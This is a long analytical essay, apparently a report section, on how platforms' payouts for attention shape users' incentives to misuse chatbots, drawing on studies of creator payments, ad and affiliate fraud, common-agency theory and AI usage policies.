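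Bloggers chose whether to join, and those who did were already more interested in popular subjects. Sun and Zhu dealt with this partly by comparing each blogger's posts with their earlier ones, which put the shift toward popular subjects at 9.3 percentage points. They also used how long and how often people had blogged to predict who would join, which raised the estimate to 13 points. The higher figure assumes that experience affects a blogger's choice of subject only by making them more likely to join, which is debatable because frequent bloggers may also follow trends more closely. Sun and Zhu found a substantial shift with both methods, and it did not fade during the study.

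The posts also became more elaborate. Participants' average post grew from 1,003 to 1,088 characters and went from 0.4 to 2.4 pictures, while other bloggers' posts got shorter and had fewer pictures. Length and pictures are rough signs of quality, but they suggest the money encouraged people to put more work into their posts. The clickbait model predicts roughly this combination of more effort and more crowd-pleasing subjects.

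The payments were small. Early in the program, a blogger earned about 69 cents per 1,000 page views. A blog with the minimum traffic needed to join, 700 views a week, would have earned about 48 cents a week and taken more than seven months to reach Sina's minimum payout. Many participants had larger audiences, and others may have hoped for one. The effect was stronger for moderately popular bloggers than for the most popular, who already covered popular subjects.

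### Studies of YouTube and TikTok

After an advertiser boycott in 2017, YouTube tightened the entry rules for its partner program, which shares advertising income with creators, and removed existing members who did not meet them. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) compares German creators just below the new subscriber threshold with those just above it, who should have been much alike apart from keeping the income. Creators who lost the income uploaded videos less often afterwards, and their videos were lower in quality and less varied.

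Creators who fell below the threshold lost their status as YouTube partners along with the money. Mainstream, niche, new and experienced creators responded differently, and Abou El-Komboz and colleagues could not explain the differences by lost income alone. They suggest that the loss of status also mattered. Even so, these fairly small channels got worse without payment, which counts against the view that paying creators only makes their work worse.

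Earlier research is mixed on whether advertising income pushes creators toward the mainstream. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues cite Kerkhof's finding that YouTube creators who put more advertising in their videos became less likely to copy mainstream content, perhaps because competition there was intense. They also cite research on online reviews in which payment attracted new reviewers, while existing ones wrote less. Introducing payment may therefore change who posts on a platform as well as what its existing users do.

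In 2023, TikTok changed how it paid creators, with a program that paid only for videos longer than one minute, regardless of subject. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the change. The number of long videos rose from 39 to 103, while the share of videos about conspiracy theories stayed about the same. The study had no comparison group of unpaid creators, so other changes could have contributed, but the increase in long videos is what we would expect if creators respond to the conditions of payment.

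Some harmful material still earns money. In *The Monetisation of Toxicity*, Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2024) collected 16,349 videos and more than 105 million comments from 20 YouTube channels that Reddit users had discussed as controversial. Some of the channels used monetization extensively despite highly toxic comments. But the researchers measured the toxicity of the comments, not of the videos, and their study can't show whether the creators would have behaved better without the income.

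### Paying for corrections on Weibo

A platform can also pay for work it has checked. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Since May 7, 2025, it has paid 5 to 50 yuan, roughly $1 to $7, for each eligible correction that its reviewers approve. Only the first approved correction of a post earns money, and each user can earn from at most three a day.

*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the 90 days before the payments began to forecast what would have happened in the next 90 days without payments.

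| Daily average | Before | Forecast without pay | Actual | Difference from forecast (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 22.1 | 37.7 | +70.9% (34.9% to 118.2%) |
| Corrections written | 17.0 | 32.0 | 76.6 | +139.5% (84.5% to 220.4%) |
| Quality, out of 5 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | −0.001 (−0.239 to +0.240) |
| Corrections on display | 2.3 | 6.6 | 5.5 | −16.5% (−38.0% to +18.6%) |

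More people took part, and corrections per active contributor rose from about 1.4 a day to 2.0. Quality matched the forecast. An AI model graded the corrections for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and its scores matched human graders' about 83% of the time. The interval includes changes of up to a quarter of a point in either direction, so a modest gain or loss in quality could have gone unnoticed.

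The extra work did not clearly reach more readers. The number of corrections on display was no higher than the forecast, and a typical correction drew about 3 likes, comments and reposts, while the forecast implied about 14. This gap is probably overstated, because the figure was only about 5 before the payments and the forecast assumed a steep rise would continue. All the estimates are vulnerable to this kind of error because Weibo introduced the payments everywhere at once, leaving no unpaid group for comparison. The increase in contributors was strongest at the start and weakened within the three months.

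In interviews with Lin and colleagues, contributors said they wanted to help others judge disputed information or keep up a public persona, as well as earn some pocket money. One said a correction took at least three to five times as long as an ordinary post, and compared submitting one to buying a lottery ticket because the reviewers' decisions were hard to predict. Some users feared that payment would encourage repetitive or misleading corrections, but there was no sign of this in the corrections' average quality. This may be partly because corrections that reviewers rejected earned nothing.

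### Token rewards on Farcaster

Farcaster, a social network like X, has many reward schemes running at once. Users can tip one another in various cryptocurrencies, and some programs hand out tokens automatically by formula. In *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) matched people who received a reward with similar people who hadn't, and compared the two groups over the four weeks before and after the reward.

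Of the eight kinds of reward that Yang and colleagues examined, four led people to post more, judging by comparisons in which the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Only two increased the likes that recipients' posts received. None increased reposts, and the automatic rewards appeared to reduce them. The researchers treat likes and reposts as signs of quality and conclude that the tokens mostly increased the quantity of posts.

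That conclusion needs some caution because a post can be good without spreading, and people who post more may simply get fewer reposts per post. The researchers also adjusted their estimates for what users did after receiving the reward. If the reward changed that behavior, the adjustment could hide or distort part of its effect. Still, the official program, which paid in a currency pegged to the dollar, had no measurable effect on how much people posted, so even a cash reward may change little.

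### Why attention can favor harmful posts

Paying for attention rewards harmful posts only if they attract more attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, using a browser extension that 742 people installed. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group, without telling them when this started. It hid anything that an algorithm predicted at least three in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. This removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies the group would have seen, and cut average toxicity by 73% compared with the other group.

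Over six weeks, people who saw less toxic text used the platforms less. An index of time spent, posts, reactions, clicks and advertisements seen fell by only 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was clearest on Facebook, where daily use fell by 1.3 minutes, or 9.2%, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements. They spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxic posts when its competitors don't may therefore lose some of its audience to them.

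Hiding posts might reduce use for reasons unrelated to toxicity, such as making a feed shorter or duller, so the researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to test the effect more directly. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. But there was only suggestive evidence that they wanted more money to read a hateful post again than a similar neutral one. Profanity made no such difference. People may click on something out of curiosity and still wish they hadn't seen it, as the clickbait model assumes.

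An 18% increase in clicks is far smaller than the difference in the invented case, where the cruel toast drew 100 times as many views as the mild one. If an ordinary post earned $1 and the toxic version earned 18% more, the extra 18 cents would cover one failed attempt at 10 cents, but not two. But averages are a poor guide to the rare post that spreads very widely, and the hope of writing one may keep people trying.

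Toxicity also spread without any payment. People in the group that saw less of it wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension never hid what they wrote. The experiment took place in the summer of 2022, according to ProMarket, about a year before X began sharing revenue with creators. On a platform that pays for attention, insults posted for money could lead unpaid users to write more toxic posts too.

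### What people do without payouts

Many people would post for attention even if it earned them nothing. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, cite a study of Reddit that found anonymous users post more when they get more attention, though they have little chance of earning money or a reputation by posting. They also cite evidence that concern for their image motivates people on Twitter.

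Creators can also make money from attention without payouts. According to a forecast that Chen and colleagues cite, payments from platforms will make up 24.4% of American creators' social media income in 2026, compared with 59% from sponsored posts. If a platform stopped paying, a typical professional would still receive most of the financial reward for attention. Someone who specializes in insults probably has fewer sponsors, so payouts may matter more to them.

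Payouts are also very uneven. Fortune (2024) reported that the video maker MrBeast had earned $263,000 from one video on X, while the commentator Dan Bongino, with more than 5 million followers, posted that he had received $379.07. On Farcaster, most rewards went to a small minority. PPC Land (2026) reported that a YouTube vice president had cited creators who earn "a few cents" to justify a new minimum of 10 million views for sharing in the income from Shorts, YouTube's short videos.

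The Sina bloggers changed their subjects for rates that would have earned many of them very little. Even when average earnings are small, people may respond to the chance of a large payment, as in the Freysa game, where players paid more in fees than the prize was worth. People may also take small payments as a sign of what a platform values. None of these studies tests these explanations separately, so it is hard to say how low a payout would have to be before people ignored it.

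### What carries over to chatbots

A public chatbot makes provocative posts easier to produce, because a user who can't draw or write a good insult can ask for one in a few seconds. In the clickbait model, this corresponds to a lower γ. When γ fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in the worked example, the average amount of tricks rose from 1.33 to 2.76. A chatbot can also check facts or improve a draft, which makes quality easier to produce, so the net effect depends on which kind of help it makes easier to get.

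Refusals counteract payouts that reward misuse. If a model answers one forbidden request in 100, a user needs 100 attempts on average to get a forbidden output. Behavioral training can therefore make harmful tricks harder while keeping help with honest work easy to get, which neither a ranking formula nor a per-view payout does. The benefit shrinks if users can copy a request that works.

Based on the evidence from people, paying by the view would probably lead some users to ask a chatbot for more attention-grabbing material. The evidence that they would ask for forbidden material is much weaker. The Sina bloggers moved toward subjects that the site allowed, such as celebrities, which did not put their accounts at risk. A chatbot's replies may also attract few readers, as most of Grok's did before it could edit photographs. On the other hand, a person using a chatbot only has to ask for an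 insult, not write it, and may feel less responsible for the result.

No published study appears to measure how payouts change what people ask of a model. A deployer such as X could use its own records to compare users who are eligible for payouts with those who aren't, but it would need to count refused requests as well as answered ones. A public feed shows mainly the requests that succeeded, and if payouts made people try harder to misuse a model that kept refusing, most of the change would be in the refusals.

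## What does advertising fraud show about policing a profitable scheme?

A deployer that shares advertising income with its users usually also decides whether they earned it honestly. If misuse draws attention that brings in advertising money, strict checks cost the deployer some of its income. Online advertising networks have had the same conflict of interest for about two decades, and economists have studied when it leads the networks to tolerate fraud.

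### Two ways to fake a click

In pay-per-click advertising, an advertiser pays each time someone clicks its ad. It bids a price per click for a keyword, such as "hotel", and sets a budget. The advertising network, often a search engine, shows the winner's ad beside its search results and on other companies' websites. Those websites, called publishers, get part of what the advertiser pays.

*Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) distinguishes two main types of click fraud. In inflationary click fraud, publishers click the ads on their own pages, or have software do it, to raise their income. In competitive click fraud, an advertiser clicks a rival's ad until the rival's budget runs out, then takes over the better ad position without bidding more.

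Wilbur and Zhu cite an average price of $35 per click for the keyword "mesothelioma attorney". They also cite an industry group's estimate that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines, and 28.1% of those on publishers' sites, may have been fraudulent in late 2007. Fraud still takes more than 20% of global spending on online ads, according to George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026). All such estimates are rough, because skilled fraudsters make false clicks look like ordinary ones.

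An advertising network is supposed to find false clicks, but it earns a share of the payment for each one it misses. In 2006 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said that advertisers would eventually lower their bids to allow for bad clicks. He called this "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Google's finance chief had warned a year earlier that click fraud could threaten the company's business. In July 2006 Google paid $90 million to settle a lawsuit over click fraud.

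### When a network gains from fraud

Wilbur and Zhu model two advertisers bidding for one ad space. The higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid for each click. Schmidt's argument holds in this model if both advertisers know how many clicks will be false. With n genuine clicks and r false ones, each advertiser then cuts its bid by the fraction r/(n + r).

Suppose 100 customers will click, and the losing bidder values the space at $100. Without fraud, it bids $1 per click, so the winner pays $100. With 25 false clicks, it bids 80 cents, and the winner pays that price for 125 clicks, which is still $100.

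Advertisers rarely know the number of false clicks in advance. The last two rows of the table apply the model to a case with a 75% chance of no false clicks and a 25% chance of 100, so the average is still 25.

| False clicks | Value of the space to each bidder | Losing bid per click | Network's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 and $100 | $1.00 | $100 |
| 25, known in advance | $100 and $100 | $0.80 | $100 |
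| 0 or 100 | $100 and $100 | $0.75 | $75 |
| 0 or 100 | $300 and $100 | $0.875 | $109 |

When the bidders are evenly matched, the winner protects itself by setting a budget for only 100 clicks. If false clicks use up that budget, the loser gets the space for free, because the model has no third bidder. Winning is therefore worth less, so both advertisers bid less. The network loses a quarter of its income, which gives it a strong reason to police false clicks.

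A bidder that values the space at $300 would rather pay for any number of false clicks than give up the space, so it sets no limit. It sometimes pays for 200 clicks, which raises the network's average income. Wilbur and Zhu suggest that a search engine might therefore work hardest against fraud on generic keywords, where bidding is close, and do less on brand names.

The figures in the table don't subtract what the network pays its publishers. If all the genuine clicks came from the search engine's own pages, and publishers kept more than about 43% of the money from false clicks, the network would end up with less than $100 even in the last row. A network that passes most of the money on to publishers has less to gain from fraud.

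The amount of fraud also depends on how publishers are paid. When fraud drives down advertisers' bids, a publisher who receives a share of the revenue loses money, while one who receives a fixed price per click does not. Wilbur and Zhu prove that revenue sharing reduces inflationary fraud for this reason, but the effect is weak if the same ads run on many sites. Revenue sharing on a social platform would have the same weakness. If 10,000 creators split a pool equally and one of them drives away an advertiser who contributed $1,000, that creator loses 10 cents.

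### Whether competition makes networks police

Other models give more optimistic results. In *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, Mungamuru and Weis (2008) model publishers, networks and advertisers together and conclude that networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Weis, who worked at Google, said in a talk on the model that better filtering can give a network a competitive advantage. In *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008) also find that better filtering benefits search engines, publishers and advertisers.

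The reasoning is plausible. An advertiser that makes more sales per paid click on one network can afford to bid more there. But this requires advertisers to notice which network filters better. Wilbur and Zhu doubt that they can, because a network that explained its detection methods would teach fraudsters how to avoid them. They also expect advertisers to keep buying from every network that earns them a profit, even if they bid less on some. Their model has only one network, so they argue this part of their case without proving it.

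Their remedy is a neutral auditor who could examine the methods in confidence. Google had already allowed one such review, in connection with the lawsuit it settled. Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University, relied partly on what Google's employees told him and concluded that the company's efforts against click fraud were "reasonable".

More recent theory accounts for filtering mistakes. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026) models a network that chooses how strictly to filter clicks and how much to pay publishers. Stricter filters also reject some honest traffic, so the network may need to pay more at the same time to keep trustworthy publishers from leaving. The model also predicts that removing dishonest publishers can backfire. Chen explained to George Mason University that when fewer of them are left, the network may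 relax its checks and the remaining ones may cheat much more.

### Who catches cheating affiliates

Affiliate marketing seems to avoid the problem of false clicks because advertisers pay only when someone buys. An affiliate, such as a travel blog, links to an advertiser's site and earns a commission if a reader follows the link and buys something. A cookie, a small piece of data in the reader's browser, records which affiliate sent them.

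Dishonest affiliates claim commissions on purchases that people would have made anyway. Edelman and Brandi (2015), in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, looked for four ways of doing this:

- Adware on a person's computer notices a visit to a merchant's site and reroutes it through the affiliate's link.
- Cookie stuffing plants the affiliate's cookie when nobody has clicked a link.
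- Typosquatting catches people who mistype a merchant's web address and sends them on through the affiliate's link.
- Loyalty software, which offers rebates or points, adds the affiliate's link automatically, even for people who never signed up for the rebates.

People in the industry generally saw adware and cookie stuffing as clear violations but disagreed about the other two practices. Edelman and Brandi think all four harm merchants.

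They used automated browsers to load more than 2 million pages in February and March 2012 and found 18,264 cases aimed at 2,446 of the 4,523 merchants they checked. They then compared merchants by who managed their affiliates.

| Manager | Usual pay | Information about affiliates | Cheating compared with in-house programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Mostly salary | Limited | – |
| Outside specialist | Flat fee, percentage or both | From several merchants | Less cookie stuffing, otherwise no clear difference |
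| Affiliate network | Percentage of commissions | From all its merchants | Less adware, more typosquatting |

Suppose a specialist charges 20% of commissions for management, while a network charges 20% for management and 30% for tracking sales. Every extra dollar of commission, deserved or not, earns the specialist 20 cents and the network 50 cents. A salaried employee gets no direct share.

A network has the best information for finding hidden adware. It also risks losing a client who discovers a clear violation it missed, as when eBay left its network after a major fraud. Typosquatting is more a matter of judgment. A network can defend it as helping customers who mistype a web address, and the network earns more by allowing it.

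The evidence is stronger for the second half of this explanation. Networks' advantage on clear violations comes mainly from adware. For adware and cookie stuffing combined, that advantage is only weakly significant, and it disappears once Edelman and Brandi add all their controls. Their finding that networks allow more borderline cheating remains with those controls, though it comes from typosquatting, not loyalty software. Since typosquatting was by far the most common practice, in-house programs had less cheating overall.

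Merchants chose their own managers, which could bias the comparison. Edelman and Brandi argue that fraud rarely influenced the choice, but they could not identify the manager for 38% of merchants.

The largest known cheats were eBay's two highest-earning affiliates, Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning, who together received more than $20 million in 2006 and 2007. Prosecutors accused both of cookie stuffing and of avoiding areas where they thought investigators worked. Both pleaded guilty. A deployer that rewards its top earners without checking how they earned the money could also end up rewarding cheating.

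### In-house staff under a revenue limit

A company that employs its own reviewers still has a conflict of interest if it profits from what they are supposed to remove. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, projected that it would earn 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. Marketing Brew (2025) reported the figure from internal documents that Reuters had obtained. Meta's spokesman called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents gave a distorted picture, according to PYMNTS.

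In this kind of fraud, unlike click fraud, the advertiser cheats the person who sees the ad. Horwitz and Tham, who investigated Meta for Reuters, reported that it banned advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta charged likely scammers below that threshold higher rates instead. The higher rates might deter some of them, but Meta would earn more from each ad the others bought.

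A high threshold protects honest advertisers from mistakes. But suppose the systems estimate a 90% chance of fraud for each of 100 advertisers, and those estimates are accurate. Leaving them all alone spares ten honest businesses and lets 90 fraudulent ones keep advertising.

PYMNTS also reported that in the first half of 2025, Meta told its enforcement teams not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of projected revenue, or about $135 million. Horwitz and Tham put Meta's income from the ads most likely to be scams at about $7 billion a year in late 2024. At that rate, the teams could have given up only about 4% of this income over six months.

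A later Reuters investigation found that about $3 billion of Meta's $18 billion in 2024 sales in China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned material, according to Fortune (2025).

### Paying in arrears

Policing costs less if fewer people try to cheat. Edelman pointed out in *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* (2008) that merchants who caught a dishonest affiliate usually withheld only the current month's pay. The affiliate kept its earlier pay, so it had little to lose by cheating. He proposed paying in arrears, so that a merchant who discovered cheating before a payment was due could cancel it. The delay gives the merchant more time to investigate and increases what a cheat stands to lose.

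Suppose a merchant catches a cheat with probability 20% each week and holds pay for four weeks. The cheat collects the first week's pay only by escaping detection four times in a row, which has a probability of

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

If the merchant paid after one week, a cheat would have an 80% chance of being paid. A cheat who earns $100 a week and spends $50 a week on adware would then make an average profit of $30 a week, but would lose an average of $9 a week if the merchant paid after four weeks.

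This assumes that each week brings an independent 20% chance of detection. If the merchant's checks can't detect a certain trick, waiting longer won't help. Edelman's own example partly allows for this. He supposes a 50% chance of catching a cheat in one month and an 80% chance in three, which is lower than the 87.5% that three independent 50% chances would give.

Edelman's later paper, *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (2009), estimates that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of its fraud, without reducing its profit, by delaying payments to affiliates for the right length of time. The estimate comes from a model, not a trial.

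Honest newcomers pay for some of this protection. Someone who earns $100 a week would receive nothing for the first four weeks and would then always be owed about $400. If they could borrow at 20% a year, waiting four weeks for $100 would cost them about $1.50, so a 1.5% bonus would make up for it. Someone who can't borrow might have to quit before the first payment arrives.

Delaying payment also means that honest affiliates lose more pay to false accusations. If each weekly check wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts, an honest account's chance of losing its first week's pay would rise from 1% with one check to 3.9% with four. Edelman recommends giving affiliates a bonus for waiting and paying those who have earned trust sooner. Under the faster payments, new affiliates, including honest ones, would still wait the longest.

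Delaying payouts for AI misuse would give targets and other users time to complain before the deployer pays. In the earlier example of a model that answers 1% of forbidden requests, a $20 reward made a 10-cent attempt profitable. If a four-week hold reduced the chance of collecting to 41%, the reward would be worth about $8.20 on average, below the $10 needed to break even. But someone who copied a trick that works half the time would still expect about $4.10 for each 10-cent attempt. Edelman likewise found that delays do little to deter cheats with unusually high profit margins.

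### Where the comparison breaks down

A false click cheats the advertiser, who pays for a customer and doesn't get one. The advertiser can lower its bid, demand a refund or move to another network, which gives the network a reason to police fraud. But if a chatbot's insults about a teacher draw 200,000 views from real readers, the advertiser gets the audience it paid for. The insults harm the teacher, who has no payment to withhold. Even if everyone knew exactly how much misuse there was, advertisers would have no reason to cut their bids unless they disliked appearing beside it.

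Competition could also discourage policing. Better click filters may attract advertisers, but a platform that removes popular misuse may lose part of its audience, as the browser experiment on toxic posts suggests.

Meta's scam ads are a closer match, because the harm there also falls on people who aren't part of the sale. Two financial professionals sued Meta after scammers impersonated them in ads for investment schemes. A federal judge in California called Meta's arguments for dismissing the case "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. People impersonated in scam ads can't punish the platform by spending less on it, and they may not have much success in court either.

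A deployer has better evidence of what happened than a network does, because it can log the user's request and the model's answer, while a false click may look exactly like a real one. This makes its task easier, but it still has to judge borderline cases, where the affiliate networks' financial interest seemed to matter most. Edits that put real people in revealing clothes, as on X, may be one such case for a deployer that earns money from the views.

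Withholding a user's pay also does less good here than in advertising. An advertising network can refund the advertiser who paid for false clicks, but a deployer that cancels a payout after the teacher complains can't undo the insult. If the deployer keeps the money, it earns more from the misuse than if it had paid the user. An outside auditor could check whether a deployer was letting profitable misuse pass, but would need to see the deployer's records of requests and payments.

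## What happens when developer and deployer pull users in opposite directions?

In the invented case, the developer wants the user to settle for the mild toast, while the platform's payout formula encourages the user to keep trying for the cruel one. Economists use the term common agency for situations where several principals set rewards or penalties for the same agent without coordinating. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) gives the examples of several regulators overseeing one company and rival interest groups lobbying the same policymaker. Here the two companies are the principals and the user is the agent.

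### Bidding for a post

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out the theory in 1986. In one version, each principal offers the agent a payment for each action it might take, and the agent chooses an action after seeing all the offers.

In a smaller version of the teacher's case, the cruel toast earns the platform $20 in advertising income and the mild one earns almost nothing. The cruel toast also does $30 of harm, of which the teacher bears $19, the developer $8 through damage to its reputation, and the platform $3 through complaints. The user doesn't mind which toast they post.

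The platform gains $17 from the cruel toast, so it would pay up to that much. The developer would pay up to $8 for the mild one. Bernheim and Whinston gave particular attention to equilibria in which each principal's offers reflect what the actions are worth to it. In these equilibria, the agent picks the action with the greatest total value to the agent and the principals. Here, that action is the cruel toast, and the platform pays the user $8 for it, just enough to match the developer's offer.

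This outcome is efficient for the two companies and the user, who together gain $9, but not once we count the teacher, who loses $19. Competition between the two companies doesn't protect her because she has no way to make an offer. If she could, she and the developer would be willing to pay up to $27 for the mild toast, enough to outbid the platform, though nobody should have to pay to avoid an insult.

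The outcome can be inefficient even if everyone affected is a principal. Two parties who both want the mild toast may each wait for the other to pay for it. Principals also can't base payments on what they don't observe, and users can hide what they do. And a developer can't realistically pay people for not writing insults, because everybody could claim the money, so it has to rely on refusals and penalties.

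Principals could use more complicated schemes than a price list. A platform might, for example, ask users what other companies had offered them and pay accordingly. According to the menu theorem, which economists proved in the early 2000s, any equilibrium outcome of such schemes is also an equilibrium outcome when each principal simply offers a menu. Whatever a principal asks, each possible answer leads to some outcome, so the principal might as well list those outcomes and let the agent choose.

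The theorem doesn't identify which menus the principals will offer. These are hard to work out because each principal's best menu depends on the others'. For each principal, Feng takes the other menus as given and builds them into the agent's preferences, so the principal faces an ordinary problem with one agent. Feng then checks whether the separate solutions are compatible. They may conflict if the agent is indifferent between two combinations of offers and the principals need it to choose different ones.

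The method misses some equilibria that depend on offers nobody accepts. In the example, the user never collects the developer's $8, but without that offer the platform could have paid almost nothing.

The method works best when each principal cares only about its own dealings with the agent. A developer doesn't meet that condition if its reputation suffers from posts that another company pays for. Feng extends the method to such cases only by making strong assumptions about how agents respond to unexpected offers, such as that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when a third becomes available. Current theory therefore has no ready formula for a conflict between a developer and a deployer.

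*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a reason principals might prefer simple payments anyway. Zuo considers principals who know the average result of an agent's effort but not how widely results vary, and who judge a contract by its worst case. Whatever contracts they use, they could do at least as well in the worst case if each paid a fixed amount plus a constant rate for each measured result.

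A rate per view is a contract of this kind. Suppose one user gets 2,000 views on every post, while another gets 200,000 views on one post in 100 and none on the rest. At 50 cents per 1,000 views, each earns an average of $1 a post. A $100 bonus for passing 100,000 views would pay the first user nothing and the second an average of $1 a post. A platform that pays a constant rate can predict its costs without knowing how unevenly views are spread. But Zuo's theorem concerns only the principals' payoffs, so a scheme that does well by that standard can still reward insults about a teacher.

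### The user's threshold

Because developers rely on penalties, the condition for a profitable attempt needs a term for them. Misuse pays for a user when

v + b > c + d·f

Here v is the expected payout from an attempt, accounting for the chance that the model refuses. The user's private, non-monetary benefit, such as amusement, is b, and c is the effort the attempt takes. The chance of detection is d, and f is the penalty for detected misuse.

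Suppose the user gets no private benefit, the effort costs $1, and there is a 5% chance of a $100 penalty. Misuse then pays if the expected payout is more than $6. Doubling the chance of detection raises this threshold to $11.

| Case | b | c | d | f | Misuse pays if v exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0 | $1 | 5% | $100 | $6 |
| Detection doubled | $0 | $1 | 10% | $100 | $11 |
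| User enjoys the result | $4 | $1 | 5% | $100 | $2 |
| Throwaway account | $0 | $1 | 5% | $0 | $1 |

If the model answers only 1% of such requests, a successful post must earn $600 for the expected payout to be $6 per request. A user who has copied a trick that works half the time needs a successful post to earn only $12 for the same expected payout.

At the starting point in the table, anyone who values the result at more than $6 will misuse the model even without a payout. If the expected payout is $3, people who value the result at less than $3 still won't misuse it. The payout therefore changes the behavior only of people who value the result at between $3 and $6. If few people fall in that range, even a badly designed scheme will cause little extra misuse.

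A payout scheme can also make a ban a harsher penalty, because the owner of an account that earns $50 a month would lose that income. This fits the behavior of the creator on X who avoided certain subjects to protect his income. People with throwaway accounts have little to lose, but they may find it harder to qualify for payouts.

### When the deployer bears only part of the harm

The deployer chooses the payout, and will set it too high if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 users have thresholds spread evenly between $0 and $20. Each extra dollar of expected payout then leads another 50 people to misuse the model. To keep the sums simple, every attempt succeeds and each person posts once. As before, a post brings the platform $20 and does $30 of harm. If the platform bears a share s of that harm, its profit from these posts is

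50v(20 − v − 30s)

The profit is highest when v = 10 − 15s, as long as that is above zero.

| Share of harm the platform bears | Most profitable payout | Posts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | 500 | $15,000 |
| 10% | $8.50 | 425 | $12,750 |
| 50% | $2.50 | 125 | $3,750 |
| Two-thirds or more | $0 | 0 | $0 |

A platform that bore all the harm would pay nothing for these posts, because each does more harm than it earns. One that bore a tenth of the harm would pay $8.50 and get 425 of them. Legal liability is one way to make a platform bear more of the harm. Real platforms seldom set a separate rate for misuse. They use the same formula to pay for insults and honest posts, which gives them another reason to keep the rate high.

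The developer can respond by making detection more likely. Suppose this adds $5 to everyone's expected penalty, as doubling detection did in the earlier example. If the platform kept its payout at $8.50, the number of misusers would fall from 425 to 175. But the platform's most profitable payout is now $11, which would result in 300 misusers and cancel half of the reduction.

The exact fraction depends on how thresholds are spread. The platform could cause all this unintentionally if it raises its rates when views fall and keeps raising them until views recover.

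### Who can detect the misuse

To penalize a user, someone has to notice the misuse and connect it with an account. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can scan requests and answers, and Anthropic has a team that monitors for policy violations. But the platform has records the developer may lack, showing which member sent a request, whether that person published the answer and how much the post earned. If the platform runs its own copy of the model, the developer may not see the requests at all.

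If the expected payout in the earlier example is $8, a 10% chance of detection would deter a user who wants only money, but a 5% chance would not. If the platform earns money from the posts, it has a reason to promise 10% and deliver 5%. The developer would struggle to tell the difference, because few reported cases could mean either that misuse is rare or that the platform isn't looking hard for it.

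The developer often depends on the platform for the penalty too. It can refuse to serve a user it can identify, but it can't close their account on the platform or cancel their payout. So the developer's main response to a high payout, raising d·f, requires help from the platform that set the payout.

### What usage policies require of deployers

A developer can try to get that help from the deployer by contract. The deployer then becomes the agent and the developer its principal. The usage policy sets out what the deployer must do, and the penalty for breaking it is losing access to the model.

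Anthropic revises its usage policy every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current version, which took effect on November 12. The policy forbids using Anthropic's products to humiliate or harass individuals or to help create sexual images of people without their consent. It also forbids jailbreaking without Anthropic's permission and using another account to get around a ban. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer or limit, suspend or end their access. Customers who buy access through another company have the same obligations. For example, a contract from Carahsoft, which resells software to the American government, requires the customer and its users to comply with the policy.

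OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that most of the Model Spec's guidelines are defaults that deployers and users can override. But Anthropic's universal standards apply to every user and every use, so a deployer can't lift them by writing different instructions. Anthropic does, however, let customers apply for adjusted safeguards for certain work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and some government customers can negotiate different restrictions.

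Anthropic's policy has no clause about deployers that pay their users, but some payout schemes would probably violate it anyway. A site that paid bounties for Claude's insults about named people, for example, would be helping to organize harassment. Paying by the view is harder to challenge, because the policy governs how people use Anthropic's products, and paying for views isn't a use of Claude. The platform in the invented case could tell the chatbot never to insult anyone, pay for whatever attracts an audience, and plausibly claim to have followed the rules.

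A clause on payouts would fit with Anthropic's existing rules. Anthropic already requires companies with public chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each session. It could also require deployers to report any scheme that pays users for what they make with the model. The latest revision drew on misuse Anthropic had observed over the past year, including commercial firms' use of Claude to run networks of fake accounts. Payouts may be missing because the company hasn't yet traced a serious problem to them.

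Even with such a clause, the threat of losing access won't always deter misuse. Suppose a platform earns $1 million a year from misuse and would lose $10 million while switching to another model if it were cut off. The threat deters it only if the chance of being cut off is above 10%. The developer would also lose the platform's fees, so it might hesitate to cut off its largest customers, whose payouts probably reach the most people.

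### Why ranking instructions isn't enough

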